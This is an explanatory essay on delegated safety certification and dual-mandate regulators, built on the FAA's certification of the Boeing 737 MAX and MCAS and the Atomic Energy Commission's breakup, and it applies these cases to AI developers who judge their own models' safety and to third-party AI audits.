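# Delegated Certification and the Separation of Promotion from Regulation: Aviation, Nuclear Power and AI

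## What are delegated certification and a dual mandate?

In delegated certification, a safety regulator authorises private individuals or firms to make official safety findings on its behalf but remains legally responsible for those findings. An agency has a dual mandate when the law requires it both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. American aviation is a well-known case of delegated certification, and American nuclear power is a well-known case of a dual mandate. People who object to letting AI developers judge the safety of their own models often cite both cases.

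The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, and it lets manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. On 8 March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a jet that dated from 1967, after Boeing employees had done much of the certification work in the FAA's name. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as the FAA's oversight.

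The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both encouraging it and regulating its safety. *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the AEC as trying to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to inhibit the industry's growth, while a growing number of critics in the 1960s found its rules too weak. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Its two successors, the NRC, which now regulates safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

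### Two separate problems

Approving a risky product requires assessing how safe it is and then deciding whether that is safe enough. Delegation raises a problem about who does the assessment, and a dual mandate raises one about what the deciding body has to achieve.

Either problem can occur without the other. In 1974 the AEC's Regulatory Division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 employees, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974). But the commissioners who oversaw the division had far greater responsibilities for developing reactors than for regulating them, and the committee wrote of growing criticism that there was a "basic conflict" between the two jobs. Having government employees do more of the safety reviews would not have resolved that conflict. Conversely, an agency responsible only for safety may still depend on findings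 made by a manufacturer's employees, in which case its single mandate helps only to the extent that those findings are sound.

The two problems need different remedies. Splitting an agency in two changes the regulator's goals but not who holds the test data. Replacing company assessors with officials changes who produces the evidence, but an agency head who wants the industry to grow will still read it with that goal in mind. NRC (2014) claimed that the United States had led the way in ensuring credible oversight by "separating the regulator from the promoter". The agency was judging its own founding, and the separation it praised addresses only the dual mandate.

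### Four ways to arrange the assessment

In self-assessment, the developer tests its own product and decides whether it is safe, without needing anyone outside to agree. It may publish the results or keep them private.

An engineer with delegated authority may sit at the same desk and draw the same salary as she would under self-assessment, but her conclusion has official standing. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, the head of the FAA may delegate to "a qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, and even the issuing of the certificate. The agency head may also withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, may reconsider anything the private person has done, and must change or reverse any action that turns out to be unreasonable or unwarranted. The main legal difference from self-assessment is that a public authority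 backs the finding and can reverse it.

The FAA calls these private persons and organisations designees. It lacks the resources to do all the certification work of an expanding industry, so it leaves routine tasks to designees and keeps its own staff for safety-critical issues and new technology. That is a reasonable use of scarce expertise, provided someone correctly separates the routine tasks from the critical ones. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that both Boeing and the FAA had failed to class the MCAS software as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn more scrutiny from the agency.

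In third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the developer tests the product or reviews the developer's safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The paper reserves "audit" for rigorous third-party work with deep, secure access to non-public information. Without that access, an outsider free of conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk, and the public is left with the company's own statements, which draw on inside knowledge but are less credible.

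In direct government testing, public officials examine the product themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested some AI models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers then fixed safety issues the two bodies had found. A licensing agency can refuse permission, but a testing body without that power can only tell the developer what it found.

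The five questions below cover important details that the names of these arrangements leave out. The answers are typical, but individual schemes differ.

| | Self-assessment | Delegation | Third-party evaluation | Direct government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | The developer | The regulator, or a company acting under its authority | Usually the developer, by contract; sometimes a regulator or customer | The government |
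| Who pays? | The developer | The company, through a salary or a fee | Usually the developer | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |
| Who sees the evidence? | The developer | The assessor; the regulator sees what it requests or what the company passes on | The evaluator, as far as the developer or the law allows | Officials, as far as the law or the developer allows |
| Who decides? | The developer | The regulator, or the designee subject to reversal | Whoever receives the report: developer, regulator or buyer | The agency if it has licensing power; otherwise the developer |
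| Who answers for a mistake? | The developer | The regulator for the finding, the company for the product | The developer for the product, the evaluator for its own report | The agency for its testing, the developer for the product |

Calling an evaluator "independent" therefore means little until the rows are filled in. An evaluator with its own offices and name may still depend on the company whose product it is judging for its next contract. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping for favourable auditors. They propose standard terms of engagement, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the firms they examine. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in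 the growth of such work, though their proposed safeguards would also apply to their own employers.

A regulator could also combine these arrangements, for example by requiring a third-party audit, repeating a few of the tests with its own staff, and then making the decision. The combined scheme would still need an answer to each of the five questions.

### Information asymmetry, conflict of interest and capture

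Three mechanisms can spoil a safety assessment, and they call for different repairs.

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other does not. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated without a command, and he found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of this result, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The committee's staff conceded that Boeing had no obligation to share it. An agency cannot easily ask about a test it does not suspect took place, though a more alert FAA might have asked. The staff sensibly concluded that the law should require disclosure.

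A conflict of interest exists when someone owes an honest judgement to one party and has reasons to please another. It can do damage even when everybody has the same information. In 2016 Boeing surveyed its employees who made findings for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from their employer over that work, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show how many findings changed as a result. A disclosure rule would be a poor remedy for such pressure, since an employee who fears for her career may hesitate to disclose it.

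Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees, so the problem lies in the deciding body itself. The committee's staff described a dispute over lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner, in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with the company. One such episode proves little, because managers sometimes have good technical reasons to overrule specialists. But several career officials documented similar reversals, and in a draft internal survey many employees of the FAA's safety organisation said their senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business aims. The staff's case for capture depends on this pattern. The evidence deserves weight, but it comes largely from the people who lost the arguments, was presented by one party's congressional staff, and does not show why each manager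 made the decision.

Capture and a dual mandate can both produce a lenient regulator, but a dual mandate is written into law. An AEC official who promoted reactors was doing what Congress had told the agency to do, whereas a captured official departs from a legal duty to put safety first. Congress can, in principle, repeal a promotional duty quickly, but it can't end capture that way because no provision creates it. Capture can develop through ordinary work, when officials learn most of what they know about a product from the company that makes it, or expect to work there later.

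### How the decision-maker's goals move the threshold

A small calculation shows why the mandate matters even when the evidence is perfect. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real product.

Suppose a product would bring society a benefit worth 100 and might cause a harm worth 10,000. If the chance of the harm is *p*, the expected harm is 10,000 × *p*. Approval is worthwhile when the benefit exceeds the expected harm, which happens when *p* is below 1%.

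A regulator who hears much about accidents and little about the good that approved products do might count the harm in full but only a fifth of the benefit. It would then compare 20 with 10,000 × *p* and approve the product only if the risk was below 0.2%. A developer who enjoys the whole benefit but would bear only a tenth of the harm, because the rest would fall on strangers, would compare 100 with 1,000 × *p* and accept a risk of up to 10%. The two thresholds differ by a factor of fifty, even though the product and the evidence are the same.

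In general, if the decision-maker counts a share *b* of the benefit and a share *h* of the harm, the threshold is

*p*\* = (*b* × 100) / (*h* × 10,000) = (*b* / *h*) × 1%.

Only the ratio of the developer's share of the benefit to its share of the harm matters. A developer who captured a tenth of the benefit and bore a tenth of the harm would be back at 1%, which is one argument for making firms liable for the damage they cause.

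If the true risk is 0.5%, the cautious regulator wrongly refuses a product with an expected net benefit of 50. If the true risk is 3%, the developer wrongly goes ahead, and society takes on an expected harm of 300 for a benefit of 100. So the example does not always favour a safety-only agency. In principle the best decision-maker weighs benefit and harm in full, and a defender of the dual mandate could say that this was the AEC's assignment. But an agency that builds and promotes a technology may not weigh the two evenly. If it counted all of the benefit and half of the harm, it would approve products with a risk of up to 2%, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from honest balancing.

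The assessor affects the decision differently, through the estimate of *p*. Suppose a decision-maker has the correct threshold of 1% and a product's true risk is 3%. If the company's engineers report 0.5%, because of pressure or error, the decision-maker approves the product. Reforming the decision-maker's mandate would not prevent this, because its threshold is already correct.

### Why AI developers' tests raise both problems

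A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. When such a company tests a model and decides for itself whether to release it, the company both estimates the risk and sets the level of risk it will accept. Boeing, by contrast, needed a certificate from an agency that could refuse to issue one.

Brundage and colleagues identify two weaknesses in developers' own estimates of risk. Developers may fail to anticipate the outside risks of what they build, and cohesive teams are prone to groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves. Companies also have an incentive to release their systems, because they compete on capability, speed and market position, yet they judge which of those systems are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a "structural conflict of interest" and warn of internal pressure on safety teams to narrow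 the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

The threshold is a separate matter. No statute requires a private company to promote AI, but its revenue gives it much the same reason to approve, and many of the people a serious failure would hurt are neither its customers nor its shareholders. How much of that harm a developer counts is an empirical question. Liability, insurance, reputation and the consciences of its staff all raise the share, and some developers may count far more than the tenth in the illustration.

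Suppose, though, that a developer does stop at a risk of 10%, and that it estimates the risk at 5% when the true figure is 15%. It would release the model, but an outside evaluator who corrected the estimate would prevent that. If the true risk were 3%, the developer would release the model even if the evaluator reported the risk exactly, and the expected harm to society would be three times the benefit.

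## How does the FAA delegate certification to manufacturers?

The FAA issues three main certificates for an airliner. The type certificate covers the design, and to get it a manufacturer must show that the aircraft complies with hundreds of detailed federal regulations. The production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building aircraft to that design. The FAA then issues an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft that matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

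A design error affects every aircraft built under the type certificate, while a factory error may affect only one. The 737 MAX received an amended type certificate, which the FAA issues for a new version of a design it has already approved. The agency's review then focuses on the changes and the areas they affect. The FAA can delegate work towards all of these approvals, and at some companies, employees acting for the agency issue the airworthiness certificates.

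### From individual designees to company units

The federal government has used private persons to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that established the present system. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, began appointing individual designees. Some examined pilots and some inspected factories. Others, called designated engineering representatives, approved technical data about aircraft designs, as employees of a manufacturer or as independent consultants.

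The aircraft industry grew quickly in the 1950s, and the agency delegated authority to whole companies for the first time, under a scheme for makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the FAA, gave it the power to delegate, and Congress carried that power over into the present U.S. Code in the 1990s without changing its substance. By then the FAA had added separate schemes for airlines and repair stations that modified or repaired aircraft.

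The 2005 rule replaced the earlier delegation programmes with a single one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company that receives the authorisation is the ODA holder. Its ODA unit, an identifiable group of at least two people, makes the findings. The rule let the FAA delegate any function the statute allowed, and it opened the programme to organisations that held no FAA certificate. Companies with older delegations had to move to ODA by November 2009, and Boeing's ODA dates from that changeover.

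The FAA maintained that the programme "does not introduce any type of self-certification". This was legally correct, since the agency keeps final authority and a company that loses its authorisation cannot appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. How much the programme differed from self-certification in practice depended on who worked in the unit and how closely the FAA supervised them.

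### Who chooses the people who make findings?

Under the earlier company schemes, the FAA approved each appointment. *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, describes how this changed under ODA. Once the FAA had approved a company's selection process, the company chose its unit members "without FAA concurrence". FAA policy set a two-year waiting period, which the agency could shorten for a company that had shown it could choose well.

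The FAA called this a systems approach. It would judge whether the company had sound procedures, qualified people and working internal checks, and hold the company responsible for its engineers instead of judging each one itself. While the FAA was drafting the rule, Boeing and other manufacturers had complained that reviewing individual members contradicted this approach. They had a point, since officials who vet hundreds of engineers one by one have less time to review the aircraft. The change also let the FAA seek civil penalties when a company broke its own FAA-approved procedures manual, which had mostly not counted as a regulatory violation under the older schemes.

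The auditors found cases in which manufacturers kept or appointed people in their units despite FAA objections. One unit member decided that an aircraft type complied with the fuel-system rules. FAA engineers said he had ignored wording that made clear it did not, and they insisted that the manufacturer remove his authority. The manufacturer disagreed and took nearly a year to suspend him, during which he continued to approve data on the FAA's behalf. Another manufacturer gave a management post in its unit to an engineer whose FAA evaluations recorded "a consistent lack of integrity" and advised against ever appointing him to represent the agency.

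A handful of cases can't show how common such appointments were. The auditors found no conflict between the programme and the statute. The FAA could still remove a unit member, but its guidance did not clearly define how an office should do so. Only three of the five FAA offices the auditors visited checked a candidate's history in the agency's database.

Communication with the FAA also became less direct. Individual designees had dealt regularly with a contact at the agency, but at Boeing, managers and advisers stood between unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of enquiries the specialists had to answer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems. He told *The Seattle Times* that designees under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA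 would, and that this check no longer existed.

### One finding, from plan to audit

In certification, the applicant shows that a design meets a rule, and the FAA finds that it does. Under delegation, the applicant still shows compliance, but someone inside the company makes the finding instead of the FAA.

A manufacturer that wants to use a new material for cabin panels must show that the material meets a fire-safety rule. It first writes a certification plan, which lists the applicable rules and how it will show compliance with each one, such as a burn test for the panel. FAA engineers normally review the plan, and this is their best chance to object before the company spends money on the work. On the 737 MAX, however, the FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the plans itself, and later let it accept more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team the FAA commissioned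 after the crashes, observed that delegating the acceptance of plans did not appear to be widespread practice at the agency.

Next the FAA decides whether the finding is routine enough to delegate or should stay with its own staff. A burn test on a panel is easy to classify, but harder cases require somebody to notice that an item is unusual. In 2007 the FAA introduced a system that scored a project's risk from 1 to 5. Engineers told the DOT Office of Inspector General that the system tended to rate projects as low risk even when the engineers had entered warning signs, such as a company's inexperience with the design. The FAA withdrew it for revision in August 2009, and its engineers went back to using their own judgement.

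The company then burns the samples and writes up the results. For other rules, it might submit calculations instead. A unit member reviews the evidence and, if it satisfies her, finds compliance on the FAA's behalf. While she does this, the FAA considers her "legally distinct" from her employer, and the company must make sure nobody interferes with her.

The FAA can check a designee's work as closely as it chooses. For an approval by an individual designee, it could examine the data and reasoning thoroughly, spot-check a few calculations, or accept the report without checking it. Before issuing the type certificate, the FAA is also supposed to review the designees' work, focusing on the greatest risks.

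FAA policy then required a supervisory visit to each company once a year and a fuller technical audit every two years, and the company also had to audit itself. A bad finding could therefore stand for a year or longer before the FAA looked again. The auditors reviewed the FAA's own audits of companies from 2005 to 2008, under the older schemes, and found 45 instances indicating that the agency had not reviewed a certification plan carefully at the start. In one, the manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had carried out critical tests on a new engine component.

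### How much the FAA delegates

By 2011, designees at one aircraft manufacturer were making about 90% of the compliance findings for a new design. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to inspector general figures quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The share can also rise during a project. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks, about a third, on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

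These percentages count tasks without measuring how much each one matters to safety. Delegating half of the work could be more dangerous than delegating 94% of it, if the half included the safety-critical tasks and the 94% did not. The tasks the FAA delegated late in the MAX's certification included system safety documents for MCAS, which is more worrying than the percentages.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. The technical review counted 45 FAA employees in the Seattle office that oversaw them, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The inspector general later counted 42 employees, including 23 engineers and three inspectors. On either count, each FAA engineer had more than 60 unit members to oversee, on top of their own certification work. A high ratio does not prove neglect, because delegation is meant to let a few officials supervise many designees. But the reviewers also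 found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited airworthiness experience, and doubted that this was enough.

Nationwide, the FAA had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, about 80 of which held ODAs, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015).

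### The case for delegation, and the standing objection

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification because the people designing a new aircraft usually know the most about it. The FAA would struggle to hire enough specialists to match them. Its certification work had grown fivefold in fifty years, according to a 1993 report by Congress's audit office that the FAA cited when it created the ODA programme. In 2015 the agency told its auditors that without ODA the production and repair of American aircraft would be "unacceptably delayed". The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2005) also supported the ODA rule, calling it "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry".

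Defenders of delegation can also cite its results. The FAA reported that approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own, though it was judging a programme it wanted to expand. The accident figures are harder to dismiss. American airlines had one passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018, when the country had more than 10 million commercial flights a year.

This record makes it hard to argue that delegation as such produces dangerous aircraft, but it is weaker evidence in favour of the ODA programme. Much of the record is due to pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, and many of the airliners in service were certified when the FAA still approved each company designee. The figures for American airlines also exclude the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened to Indonesian and Ethiopian carriers flying an aircraft the FAA had certified.

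Critics have long objected that the company employs and pays the person who makes the finding. This conflict of interest existed before ODA, because many individual engineering representatives also worked for manufacturers, but ODA gave the company a say in who got the job. Fourteen of the 36 parties that commented on the proposed rule opposed it, including two unions that represent FAA staff, and more than one commenter wanted the agency to hire inspectors instead. The FAA answered that critics were overstating the problems because they did not know how many designees were already working without trouble.

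Evidence for the objection existed well before the crashes. A settlement between the FAA and Boeing, in force from January 2016, required that the holders of the top two posts in Boeing's ODA "will not advocate" for the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the FAA had found, in its enforcement cases, Boeing employees representing the company's interests when they were supposed to represent the agency's. Boeing was not the only company with this problem. In 2015 the DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed self-audits in which four companies had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure.

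### What auditors and unions warned before the crashes

The 2015 audit called delegation "an essential part of meeting FAA's certification goals" but criticized the FAA for focusing its limited attention on the wrong things. Roughly half of the 123 findings from the team audits of five companies concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors. In one case the FAA and a company took more than a year to resolve a problem with informal notes left in a project folder.

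The FAA left more serious work undone. Of the 159 inspectors and engineers on six oversight teams, 70 did not complete the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014, partly because the teams had misunderstood the requirement. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work on the FAA's behalf and reviewed nine of them. The auditors' statistician thought a proper sample would have been almost 60. Another 411 such people worked at suppliers' sites, and the FAA checked 16 of them, all in the United States, although about a quarter of the 411 worked abroad.

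The FAA did not know whether it had enough staff to oversee Boeing. It used a computer model to estimate how many people its offices needed, but left out the Boeing office, its largest, because the company was so unusual.

The auditors and the manufacturers both wanted the FAA to finish moving to oversight of systems and to concentrate on the highest risks. Unions representing the agency's engineers and safety specialists opposed this direction. In February 2017 they sent FAA managers a dissent against a planned reorganisation, which they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They objected to moving officials from work at the start of a project to audits after approval, because by then unsafe aircraft might already be carrying passengers and the chance of catching a fault was low. They wrote that assuming a company with money at stake would always make the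 right finding "contradicts human nature". The unions had jobs to protect, but their argument about timing does not depend on their motives, and the 45 cases from 2005 to 2008 support it.

In its reply to the 2015 audit, the FAA promised to give its oversight teams risk-based tools by 31 March 2017. It approved the 737 MAX about three weeks before that deadline, on 8 March. Nearly four years later, the inspector general was still telling the agency to develop a "risk-based approach" to ODA oversight, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

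## What went wrong in the certification of the 737 MAX?

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, the main rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737 and called the result the MAX. That November the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 201 of them, as part of what was then Boeing's largest order.

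Airlines could also expect to save on training. The FAA sets the training that pilots need for a new version of an aircraft at one of five levels, from A, where a pilot may only have to read a bulletin, to E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing designed the MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 would need no more than level B, which involves computer lessons and a short test. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told senior staff in May 2013 that the aim was 16 hours of level B training or less, and he listed the addition of MCAS among his concerns. Four years before the MAX carried passengers, Boeing therefore had a commercial reason to keep MCAS from looking like a major change.

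### Why the MAX needed MCAS

The 737 of 1967 sat low to the ground so that passengers could board by stairs and ground crews could lift luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the version before the MAX hung 17 inches above the ground, compared with at least 28 inches on the 787. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in that space, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

The new position changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle of attack pushed the nose up further, bringing the aircraft closer to a stall. Pilots also noticed that the control column's resistance slackened during the wind-up turn, a tight manoeuvre that the FAA requires in flight tests. The column should resist the pilot's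 pull smoothly throughout the turn. Boeing considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilot. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and do so again after the pilot corrected it, for as long as the false reading lasted.

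Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the stick. Boeing's engineers knew how to build these protections. They also had reason to expect bad readings, since the sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair or adjustment.

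### Why one sensor seemed enough

Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a "catastrophic" condition, one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Whether MCAS could rely on one sensor therefore depended on how severe the consequences of a false activation might be.

Boeing reasoned that pilots would treat a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the trim motor drives the stabiliser towards its limit, and would follow the procedure they had learned for it. The aircraft would survive if they completed the procedure within four seconds, the time FAA guidance assumed. Relying on that assumption, Boeing rated the failure as "hazardous", one class below catastrophic, so its assessment did not call for a second sensor.

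Of the two test pilots in the 2012 simulator tests, one took more than ten seconds to react and the other, with help from a colleague, took about four. An engineer then asked colleagues whether to keep the failure's hazardous rating, relying on pilots' training and knowledge of MCAS, or to rate it catastrophic on the assumption that some pilots would react too slowly. Boeing kept the lower rating. Two pilots were far too few to show how often crews would be slow, but because one of them was, there was good reason to test more.

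The comparison with a runaway stabiliser was also weak. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor sets off other alarms at the same time, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had never tested how the combined alarms would affect pilots' choice of procedure. Boeing's four-second assumption came from FAA guidance on reaction times. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support that guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer to react than it suggests, so a government engineer who applied it could have made the same mistake.

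### The change of March 2016

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when it neared a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The larger movement made engineering sense because tail surfaces have less effect at low airspeed. But MCAS could now respond to a false reading soon after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and has little height to lose.

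A change this large warranted reassessing the hazard rating. Boeing repeated the finding about reaction times in almost the same words in its internal requirements documents for MCAS from July 2015, before the change, to June 2018, more than a year after certification. The technical review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function.

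Boeing had another chance to reconsider MCAS in June 2016, when a test pilot on a low-speed manoeuvre found it undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer accepted that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, but did not think this was a safety problem. Those at a meeting on 22 June concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS for a faulty sensor, and that the small changes it had agreed on needed no extra flight tests.

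The committee's staff picked out these questions in hindsight, from the thousands that a large engineering programme produces, but the engineers still settled them with a confident email and a meeting when a simulator could have tested the answer. One of the people raising concerns was a member of Boeing's ODA unit, who had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. These concerns, like the slow simulator result, never reached the FAA. Teal later confirmed that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly.

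### What Boeing told the FAA

In the spring of 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. One of them wrote that presenting it as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older function that also moves the stabiliser automatically. A member of the ODA unit agreed to the plan.

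Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its staff had repeatedly named the system to the FAA and described it as new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had given the agency this information, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. Boeing also maintained that it had told the FAA many times about the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA personnel had watched the enlarged version during test flights.

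The technical review's findings suggest how the FAA could have been badly informed despite all this. Information about MCAS reached separate groups within the agency in fragments, and the certification documents would not have shown its engineers which signals the software used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The MAX certification produced 88 issue papers, which work through particular features of a design, but none dealt specifically with MCAS. The reviewers believed such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

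FAA engineers originally planned to check the most important documents themselves. In April 2015 they delegated several items in the stabiliser plan to Boeing's unit but kept the stabiliser safety analysis, which covered MCAS. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to the unit. The FAA also kept the safety analysis for the flight control computer, which runs the MCAS software, until January 2017. It then rejected a revision that needed corrections and, in the same response, delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later. It had lost its best remaining opportunity to examine MCAS as a whole when it delegated these two approvals, although its engineers might still have missed the danger because the documents described the system so poorly.

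### How MCAS left the pilots' manual

On the morning of 30 March 2016, the leaders of the MAX programme approved the enlarged MCAS. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official to ask whether the company could remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that pilots would not notice the system and that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know that MCAS had been enlarged, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew.

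Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later defended leaving MCAS out of the manual by arguing that a manual should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft and omit details of its systems. That is a reasonable principle, since pilots have to find the right page quickly in an emergency. But the engineer who weighed the hazard rating in 2012 had asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react in time. Boeing was now relying on pilots to recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser without knowing what had caused it.

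### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 28 October 2018, in Denpasar, a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to one of the airline's MAX aircraft. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain wrote up the warnings he had seen but did not mention the stabiliser's movements or the switches that had stopped them.

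The aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13 minutes after take-off the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found in simulator tests that the control column became too heavy to move after only two activations without a correction. Their final report listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the report treated Boeing as the catalyst but found that the crash would not have happened without other failures.

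A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed should have been standard on every MAX. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working warning. Boeing had identified the fault by August 2017. A member of the ODA unit consented to a plan to postpone the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA at once. Boeing did not acknowledge the fault publicly until after the Lion Air crash.

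Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had begun giving false readings shortly after take-off, and MCAS had activated four times. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by the false readings, as the single probable cause.

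American investigators disagreed with part of this. They had wanted the report to list the crew's handling of the emergency among the causes, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. When the Ethiopian bureau left their comments out of its final report, NTSB (2022) published them itself, an unusual step. The NTSB also concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and it countered that Boeing had informed every operator about MCAS four months before the crash. The crew's actions may well have mattered. But if a bird caused the false readings, the case against relying on one sensor is stronger, because aircraft often hit birds.

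### The FAA's decision between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded crews of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Neither the directive nor a bulletin Boeing had issued the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked for more information.

In December the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying and relied on its directive to contain the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. The committee made the FAA's analysis public a year later.

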